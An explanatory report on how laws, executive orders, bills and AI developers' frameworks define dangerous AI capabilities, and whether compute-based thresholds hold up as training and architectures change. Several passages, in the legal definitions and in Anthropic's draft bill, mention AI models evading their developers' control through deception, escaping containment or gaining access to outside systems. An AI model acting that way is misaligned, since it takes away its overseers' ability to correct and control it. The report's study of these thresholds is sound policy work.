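# Defining dangerous AI capabilities without reference to architecture, and whether the thresholds hold when AI systems change

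## What is a capability threshold, and when is it architecture-neutral?

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a law or a company's own policy requires the developer of an AI model to act. The developer may have to test the model further, guard it against theft, report it to a government or hold back its release. These thresholds apply mostly to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, and cover abilities that could help someone cause great harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Because such abilities are hard to measure, many rules use a stand-in, most often the amount of computation used to train the model.

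A definition is architecture-neutral if people can apply it without knowing the model's internal design. A rule covering every model that can do a certain thing is neutral, but it stops being neutral if it applies only to models of a certain design. Lawmakers have a practical reason to want neutral definitions, because amending a statute can take years and engineers may change how they build AI in the meantime.

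### How developers build and run a model

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights or parameters. A model's architecture is the design of its network. Most leading models use the transformer architecture, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. The transformer's "attention" mechanism helps the network focus on the most relevant parts of its input.

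Developers begin with pretraining, in which they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. A language model, for instance, learns to predict the next piece of a text. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes what the model can do. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as answers to mathematics problems. Another method is distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" and can pick up much of its skill cheaply.

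Inference means running a finished model, and engineers can choose how much computation to spend on it. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers uses more computation than one that answers at once, and it often does better on hard problems. Developers also put models inside a scaffold, which is software, tools and instructions that let the model act over many steps, for example by searching the web and keeping notes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore distinguishes models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

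The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step on numbers stored in a binary form of scientific notation. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Executive Order 14110, the American order examined below, used both measures, with a total of 10^26 operations for a model and a speed of 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster. At that speed, a cluster would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. The total is less exact than it looks because developers and regulators have no agreed standard for what to count. According to the same article, most estimates cover only the final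 pretraining run and leave out test runs and post-training.

### From the harm to the number

Every threshold rests on a chain of reasoning that starts with a harm people want to prevent, such as deaths from a biological weapon. The next link is a capability that would make the harm more likely, such as the ability to guide an untrained person through acquiring the weapon. The last link is a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to go with the capability, such as training compute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a type of threshold for each link.

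A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. Other industries have used such limits for decades. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. An AI version might cap, in percentage points, any increase in the chance that cybercriminals use a system to do a given amount of damage. Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as the most principled kind, but they do not think anyone can yet estimate AI risks well enough to rely on them.

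A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, which testers can examine more easily than they can estimate the probability of disaster. But risk also depends on how many people want to do harm, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared, so the same model may pose a serious danger in one setting and a small one in another. Testers also generally cannot measure a model's abilities until its developer has trained it, which is too late for a rule about how to conduct the training.

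Training compute solves the timing problem, since a developer can estimate it before the run begins and an inspector can verify it afterwards. But it measures risk only indirectly. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper on how statutes might define the most advanced models, points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and that definitions built from nested proxies easily drift from their purpose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats some drift as unavoidable, because a useful threshold is a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. A threshold also draws a sharp line even though most risks rise continuously.

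A rule can set its threshold on compute, capability or risk. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, uses capability, since it directs agencies to set a threshold with a classified benchmark of cyber skills. Koessler and colleagues recommend using all three measures for different purposes. Compute would serve as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, capability would trigger safety measures, and risk estimates would inform where to set the capability threshold. This division makes sense because each measure becomes available at a different time and with a different degree of confidence.

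Whether a definition is based on compute or on ability does not settle whether it is architecture-neutral. A rule based on compute need not mention the network's design, and a rule based on ability can rest on assumptions about the kind of model that will have it.

### Three kinds of change

Writers on AI policy often use "architecture" for anything new in how AI works. These changes may be of three different kinds, which make different words in a definition harder to apply.

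A new network design may not fit a compute threshold. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, discuss spiking neural networks, whose units send brief pulses only when some input triggers them. On "neuromorphic" chips, which are modelled on the brain, these networks compute with pulses, and the paper concludes that thresholds in FLOP do not fit them. The argument is about measurement, and the paper does not present a spiking model with dangerous abilities. The language-model benchmark it cites ran a 3-billion-parameter transformer on IBM's NorthPole chip, so the hardware was new but the network was conventional. Kashif and colleagues also read FLOPs as operations per second, although the training thresholds they criticise count total operations. Their main concern still holds, because if a machine learned by some process other than long sequences of arithmetic,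 regulators would have no obvious total to compare with the limit.

A new training method can leave the network's architecture unchanged. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that early rules for the most advanced models relied on the computation used in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning has since become relatively more important. The same applies to distillation, where a student model may have the same type of network as its teacher and differ only in how it acquired its abilities.

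The third kind of change is in how people use or combine models after training. They can give a model more time to reason, put it in a better scaffold or set several models to work together. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing inference, gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons for longer. The paper offers no measurement of this hundredfold gap. It also calls the two arrangements "architectures", although both could use the same network design.

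So far, training and use have changed much more than network design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation during use, and less from larger models alone, while the transformer has remained the usual design. When someone argues that a threshold has failed because of "new architectures", their evidence will usually be about changes in training or use.

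### Two definitions in one executive order

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it with Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025 (White House, 2025). The order is still useful to study because it contained two very different tests for the same category, the "dual-use foundation model". Developers train a foundation model on broad data and can adapt it to many tasks. "Dual-use" means that people can use it for good or harm. The table sorts the main phrases from the text in the Federal Register (2023).

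| Where | Words of the order | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3(k) | "trained on broad data"; "generally uses self-supervision" | Training data and method |
| Section 3(k) | "at least tens of billions of parameters" | Size of the network |
| Section 3(k) | "applicable across a wide range of contexts" | Breadth of use |
| Section 3(k) | "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" | Ability at dangerous tasks |
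| Section 4.2(b) | more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" | Training compute |
| Section 4.2(b) | more than 10^23 operations, "using primarily biological sequence data" | Training compute and type of data |

The definition in section 3(k) mixes two kinds of condition. Self-supervision is a training method in which the training signal comes from the data itself, as when a model learns to predict the next word of unlabelled text. The number of parameters is a measure of size. Neither condition names the transformer, but both presuppose a large neural network that has learned by predicting data. The word "generally" leaves some room for other training methods, but the minimum number of parameters has no such qualifier. Because the definition joins its conditions with "and", a literal reading excludes a model with 5 billion parameters, whatever that model could do.

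The part about ability makes no such assumptions, so it could apply to a system of any design. It gives three examples of dangerous performance. The first is substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Specialists call this uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with other available resources. The other two are powerful cyber operations through automated discovery of software flaws, and the evasion of human control through deception. A model also qualifies if someone "could easily" modify it to perform at that level, and safeguards against misuse do not exempt it. However, the wording is vague. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that nobody can determine whether a model shows "high levels of performance" with the certainty that a count of operations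 allows.

Section 4.2(b) told the Department of Commerce to set technical conditions for the models that companies had to report, and it provided an interim test, based on the number of operations used in training, until the department did so. The test covered "any model" above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *Legal Considerations* puts the largest training runs of its time at 5×10^25 FLOP or fewer, so the general limit was a little above the models that then existed. The order counted both integer and floating-point operations, so developers could not avoid the limit simply by switching to integer arithmetic.

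The interim test appears more architecture-neutral than the other, since it sets no minimum size or training method. It still works only if training consists of operations that someone can count.

The two definitions would not have covered the same set of models. A model trained on 10^24 operations of genetic data and useful only to biologists would meet the interim test but probably fall outside section 3(k), which requires broad data and a wide range of uses. A general model trained on 5×10^25 operations that proved very good at breaking into computers could satisfy section 3(k) without meeting the interim test. The reporting duties depended on the operation count. Companies above the limit had to give the government, among other things, the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find a model's flaws and dangerous behaviour. Compute thus determined which models' capabilities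 officials would be told about, which is the role Koessler and colleagues favour for it.

### Whether a definition applies, and whether it finds the dangerous systems

When developers build a new kind of system, a definition can fail in two ways that are worth checking separately. People may be unable to tell whether the new system falls inside the definition, or the definition may no longer pick out the dangerous systems.

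A limit in FLOP might not apply to a spiking network, because there might be no meaningful total to compare with 10^26. The limit does apply to a distilled model, since anyone with the developer's records can count the operations that trained the student. But that total may be far below the limit even though the student has much of its teacher's ability, so the limit can miss a dangerous model, which makes it under-inclusive. It can also be over-inclusive, because a developer might use more than 10^26 operations to train a model that poses little risk.

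Definitions based on ability hold up better when a system's design changes, but they can still leave it unclear which models count. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities, sets no fixed threshold for parameters or training compute, and includes agents and groups of agents as well as single models. That wording would cover almost any new design, but a developer could not tell from it whether a particular model was advanced enough to count. That is acceptable in a report describing its own scope, but a company facing penalties would need a clearer line.

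## How do current and proposed laws define the models they cover?

Statutes can give the same training compute threshold different legal effects. It may be a necessary condition, so that the law covers no model below it, or a sufficient condition, so that the law covers every model above it whatever its abilities. Or it may create a rebuttable presumption, under which officials treat a model above the threshold as dangerous enough to be covered unless its developer persuades them otherwise. Laws also differ in who applies the test. A developer can count its own training operations, but a test of ability needs someone to run it and someone to judge the result.

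### The European Union's presumption

As adopted in 2024, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act defines a general-purpose AI model broadly. Under Article 3(63), it is a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition mentions self-supervision on large amounts of data, as Executive Order 14110 did, but only as an example, introduced by the word "including". A model trained another way would still qualify if it were general enough.

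Companies that develop these models and put them on the market, called providers, must document them and adopt a copyright policy. The provider of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" must also test it for serious risks, reduce those risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also add a model to the group if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

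The legal test is therefore capability, and compute is evidence of it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notice, the provider may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the provider, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model remains classified as one with systemic risk.

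The Commission can also designate a model that does not exceed 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria it should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and tools, and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it. Some criteria, such as the number of parameters, might not suit other kinds of AI as well as they suit today's neural networks. But the Commission weighs the list as a whole, so it can still designate a model when one criterion does not apply.

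The Act's two tests can come to classify the same model differently. "High-impact capabilities" is a relative threshold, set by comparison with the best models. As those improve, an older model may no longer match them, even though it can help someone make a weapon just as well as before. The presumption applies above a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so it covers more models as developers use more compute. A provider whose model is slightly above that threshold could therefore fall under the presumption but have a stronger argument against it each year.

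In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how to count training compute. They are not binding, but they show how the Commission reads the law. The total covers pretraining, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material that another model produces). A provider may estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the fraction of peak speed the chips achieved. For example, 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 72 days, perform about 5×10^25 FLOP.

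The guidelines also allow an estimate from the network's design. For a standard transformer, the provider multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (pieces of text), and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens again comes to about 5×10^25 operations. The hardware method works for any network that runs on such chips. The presumption is also architecture-neutral, but the design-based estimate is not, because the factor of six depends on how a transformer is built.

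The guidelines suggest 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model belongs to the broader category of general-purpose models, if it can also generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech would not count, however much compute went into it.

### A common template in three American states

California was the first US state to regulate frontier model developers directly, according to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Governor Gavin Newsom signed its law, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, and Illinois with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as one regulatory template, to which Illinois has added mandatory independent audits.

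The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* shows how the template works. A "foundation model" is an AI model that meets three conditions:

- it is "trained on a broad data set";
- it is "designed for generality of output";
- it is "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks".

A "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A model must meet both criteria and no others apply, so a developer cannot avoid the classification by showing that its model is harmless, and no official can designate a model below the compute threshold. The states also did not adopt the equivalence clause in early drafts of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

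This wording is less specific about a model than section 3(k) of Executive Order 14110 was, since it drops the minimum parameter count and the reference to self-supervision. The underlying definition of AI is also broad and names no technique. California's code, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. New York uses the same words, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*. In practice, then, the three conditions and the operation count limit which models are covered.

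The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A model pretrained with 9×10^25 operations would therefore exceed the threshold if its developer used another 2×10^25 for reinforcement learning. Counting this later training accounts for part of the shift from pretraining to post-training, but the count excludes computation used to run the finished model.

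The provision is less clear about a company that modifies someone else's model. Suppose a small firm downloads a model trained with 2×10^26 operations and fine-tunes it for a few hours. If the total includes the original run, the firm's version is a frontier model. But the provision refers to modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so the firm could argue that it should count only its own work. In the same situation, the European guidelines generally treat the company as a new provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

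#### The revenue test

The states use revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties, not to define a frontier model. In Illinois, a "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor. A smaller developer with a model above 10^26 operations must still publish basic information about the model and report serious safety incidents.

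Analysts for the California Legislature describe the same $500 million test in SB 53. The Illinois definition refers to gross revenue from any source, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would probably count as large, while a start-up with billions in investment and no revenue would not. California's lawmakers knew that their law might miss dangerous models. Their findings in SB 53, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), state that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may later pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation.

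#### What New York removed

New York first enacted a different definition. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes two ways a model could qualify as a frontier model. Either its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, or its developer distilled it from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. The law defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar capabilities". A "large developer" was one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models.

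The governor signed that version on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with the legislature, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendment replaced the original article of the state's business law with a new one, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows. The final version follows California on which models the law covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also replaced the spending test for large developers with a revenue test, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes that fewer developers will have the additional obligations as a result.

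The changes affect the range of models covered in opposite directions. Removing the cost floor extends the law to more models. A cost of $100 million for 10^26 operations is one dollar per 10^18 operations. If prices fell below that, developers could have trained models just over the compute threshold without meeting the old cost test, whereas cheaper computing does not reduce the new definition's coverage.

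New York's law covers fewer models without the distillation clause. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, $5 million buys 5×10^24, so the old law could have covered a student model trained with a twentieth of the compute the new one requires. The new text counts modifications to a "preceding foundation model", but a student trained from fresh weights on a teacher's answers does not obviously modify the teacher. One weakness of the old clause was that someone had to judge whether the student's capabilities were "similar" to the teacher's, but it was the only part of the three state laws aimed directly at distillation. New York dropped it for consistency with California.

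#### How the states bring in dangerous abilities

A model's abilities play no part in whether the state laws cover it, but they matter for what a large developer must do next. The enacted Illinois law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of three ways:

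- the model gives "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The engrossed text excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The definition does not mention the model's internal design.

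A large developer must then describe in its framework how it defines and assesses thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose such a risk. The legislature specified the harm and the amount of compute, but left each company to set the capability threshold that connects them. This follows the order that Koessler and colleagues recommended, but it lets companies choose the thresholds they must act on.

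### The June 2026 executive order

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes a Trump administration intent on winning the AI race and removing rules it considers burdensome, while the states kept passing laws. In line with that policy, the executive order of June 2, 2026 on AI innovation and security creates a category of "covered frontier model" but attaches no compulsory duties to it.

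The White House gave agencies 60 days to set up the classified cyber tests and the threshold for the category. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. A model enters the category if and only if the director finds its cyber abilities strong enough, whether its training took 10^24 operations or 10^27.

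This is the most architecture-neutral of the American definitions, because testers can give the same hacking tasks to a system of any design. It is also the narrowest in subject, since a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would not qualify unless it was also good at cyber operations. Because the tests are classified, a developer cannot tell from the order whether its model meets the threshold. The order addresses this with a voluntary framework in which companies can ask the government about models still under development.

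Developers who take part may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The category also has a defensive purpose, since the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order states that these provisions do not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. The threshold is secret and adjustable, which would be hard to defend if fines depended on it, but crossing it carries no penalty.

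The government is willing to go further than the order. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Washington forced Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026.

### The FRONTIER Act

H.R. 9925, a bill in Congress, would bring the states' approach into federal law and make the duties compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By mid-October, Congress had not passed any federal AI law.

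The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats the states' three conditions for a foundation model, adding only that someone must offer or use the model in interstate or foreign commerce. It also repeats the threshold of 10^26 operations and the rule that compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts towards it. Like the state laws, it has no provision for rebuttal or designation. The bill would let an official in the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

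The bill differs more in how it sorts companies. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, lists transparency reports and incident reporting as the basic duties of any frontier model developer. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending over the previous 36 months, must also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, must also have a licensed outside organisation assess whether the developer is controlling catastrophic risk adequately. The analysis estimates that about five companies are in this group.

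The bill grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. That proposal's June 2026 draft relied on revenue alone, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* objected that a laboratory with plenty of capital but no revenue could train frontier models without having any duties under it. The new bill would give such a laboratory the basic duties, but because the higher tiers require both revenue and spending, the laboratory could spend $12 billion and still not count as large.

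The earlier draft, *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), gave several alternative descriptions of AI. One covered systems designed to think or act like a human, "including cognitive architectures and neural networks", but a system could qualify under any of the others, so the definition was not limited to neural networks. The FRONTIER Act drops the list and uses the definition of AI from a 2020 statute.

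The federal bill's definition of catastrophic risk uses the states' figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but it replaces Illinois's phrase "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available" and adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons. Testers applying the bill would therefore compare a model with what people can find elsewhere, rather than with a human specialist, which is closer to the idea of uplift. A model that gives competent but less than expert help could fall under the federal wording and outside the Illinois one if the same help were not available from public sources.

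### Anthropic's proposal and draft bill

In June, Anthropic (2026) published the *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal for federal law that would cover developers of models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP to train. That threshold is the same as the EU's and a tenth of the one in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act. The developer must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, so a laboratory with no customers could still be covered if it spent enough.

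Anthropic says its proposal covers models with capabilities strong enough to pose catastrophic risks. However, the criteria use only compute and money, so a model above 10^25 FLOP from a large enough company would count even if it were useless for causing harm. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. The proposal does use capability for some duties. For example, a developer must publish a new report on a model before general release if it is materially more capable than the developer's earlier models in any of four risk areas: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

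In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill. According to CNA, which summarised the report, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for an order to block the model.

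Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft puts the June framework into legislative language and takes its risk threshold directly from California law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted Cimino's statement, replied that the limits were too high. He pointed to an incident earlier in the year involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident caused less harm than the limits require, but he thought any reasonable person would want it reported. Cimino said the draft does require developers to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

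The draft uses the same figures as California's law, which uses them to describe a risk that companies must look for and manage. Under the draft, an official must also prove to a judge, before anyone has been hurt, that a risk of that size is imminent. Several critics quoted in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, also by Mowshowitz, objected to this requirement. One of them, Nathan Calvin, noted that the agency would also have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in its emergency powers and rulemaking provisions. He added that limiting those powers might make sense to someone who feared that a president would use them against a company he disliked.

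### One model under each set of rules

In a hypothetical case, a company trains a general-purpose language model with 5×10^25 FLOP, using 4×10^25 for pretraining and the rest for reinforcement learning. The company has no larger model. It earns $800 million a year from AI and spends $2 billion a year on AI research.

| Rules | What the test measures | Legal effect of the test | Who applies it | The model with 5×10^25 FLOP |
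|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Capability compared with the most advanced models, with compute above 10^25 FLOP as evidence | Rebuttable presumption; the Commission can also designate models below the limit | Provider notifies, Commission decides | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities |
| California, New York (as amended) and Illinois | Breadth, and compute above 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | Necessary and sufficient | Developer counts, state enforces | Outside |
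| Executive order of June 2026 | Cyber capability in classified tests | NSA director's decision is necessary and sufficient; participation is voluntary | NSA director | Depends on its cyber skills |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Breadth, and compute above 10^26 operations; revenue and spending for heavier duties | Necessary and sufficient | Developer counts, Commerce Department oversees | Outside |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Compute above 10^25 FLOP, and either AI revenue or research spending | Necessary and sufficient | Developer counts, an agency oversees | Inside |

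The company would have to notify the European Commission because its model was trained with five times the compute set as the European threshold. The three states would require nothing for this model, not even the basic transparency report. The company's revenue is well above $500 million, but the revenue test applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model, and this model used half the compute needed to qualify as one.

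Small changes to the facts alter these results. If the company later spent another 6×10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1×10^26, and the model would fall under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act even though its network design had not changed. If the company had no revenue and spent only $400 million a year, Anthropic's proposal would no longer cover it, but the European presumption would still apply because it does not depend on the developer's size.

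If instead the training went badly and the model is far behind its competitors, the company could use its test results to argue to the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. Anthropic's proposal has no such exception, so it would still cover the model.

The model might also have been distilled from a much larger one that met both of New York's original tests. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, training it would have cost $50 million, ten times the minimum for distilled models in the original RAISE Act. The original act would have covered it if its capabilities were similar to the larger model's, but the amended law does not.

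Finally, the model might turn out to be exceptionally good at breaking into computer networks. This would not affect whether the state laws or the FRONTIER Act cover it, because none of them defines covered models by ability. The NSA director could designate it as a covered frontier model under the June order, but the company could still release it without giving the government early access.

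## How do AI developers define dangerous capabilities in their own frameworks?

The state laws leave each large developer to decide which capabilities count as dangerous, which the leading companies had begun doing before those laws existed. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each document lists capability thresholds and the precautions the company expects to take when a model reaches them.

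The latest editions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025). Google's dates from April and was still its newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026). In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

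### Biological and chemical weapons

Most misuse thresholds compare what people could do with a model and without it. The table divides each company's wording into the people who get help, the task, the baseline for comparison and the severity of the result.

| Threshold | Who gets help | To do what | Compared with what | How severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | Make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon, and deploy it | Not stated | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
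| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team, for example one that includes recent PhDs | Design and deploy a new weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist | A world with only "the best AI models as of 2023" | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
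| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or have the model make a threat by itself | Not stated | For a new threat, comparable to the most dangerous class of biological agents |
| Google, uplift level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Carry out attacks in "reference scenarios" | A world without generative AI | "Severe scale" |

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons and OpenAI's High threshold describe almost the same event, in which someone with basic scientific training makes a weapon that already exists. Both leave it to judgment how much the model must help. Anthropic's wording is "significantly help", and OpenAI's is "meaningful counterfactual assistance", where "counterfactual" means the help must add to what the person could have done without it.

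Google's wording is more general. It also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, and it describes attackers by their resources instead of their training. But it does not describe the reference scenarios, which contain much of the threshold's content, so an outsider could not apply the threshold from the published wording alone. Google also has a lower "tracked" level, which a model reaches if the likely attacks by the same actors would cause significant but not severe harm.

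A model meets one branch of OpenAI's Critical threshold if, once connected to laboratory tools and equipment, it can complete the whole process of engineering or synthesising a biological threat without human intervention. Uplift does not apply here, because there is no human user whose abilities the model increases.

### Cyberattack

Anthropic's list contains no threshold for cyberattack, although the company's June 2026 proposal for federal law named offensive cyber operations as one of four risk areas. Google has one, in the same form as its threshold for weapons. A model reaches it by providing enough uplift with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The threshold does not specify who the attackers are.

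A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for cyber capabilities if it removes the bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. It could do this by carrying out entire attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws that matter in practice. A model with tools meets the Critical threshold if it can develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also meets the Critical threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

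These definitions mostly describe what the model does, so testers do not have to recruit novices and compare their work with and without it. Instead, they measure the model against the targets' defences. A "hardened" system in 2028 may be much harder to enter than one in 2025, particularly if defenders use AI to repair their software. An unchanged model could then meet the threshold in one year and fall short of it a few years later.

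OpenAI has already applied the Critical definition to a model, GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. By September 1, after further tests, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold, as it announced in *Path to Astra*. Version 2 of the framework calls for OpenAI to halt development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused the work involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls.

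### Automated AI research

The danger from a model that speeds up AI research is less direct. It could bring about all the other dangerous capabilities sooner, perhaps before anyone has prepared safeguards. Because the model helps the company's own researchers, the company can look for the effect in its own work. Google plans to use such evidence because it does not expect anyone else to put much more effort into automating AI research than it does.

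All three companies describe the danger in two ways, by the staff a model could replace or assist and by the pace of progress.

| Company | Replacing or assisting researchers | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. Critical: a "superhuman research-scientist agent" | Critical: a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
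| Google | A model can do the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at about the same cost | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

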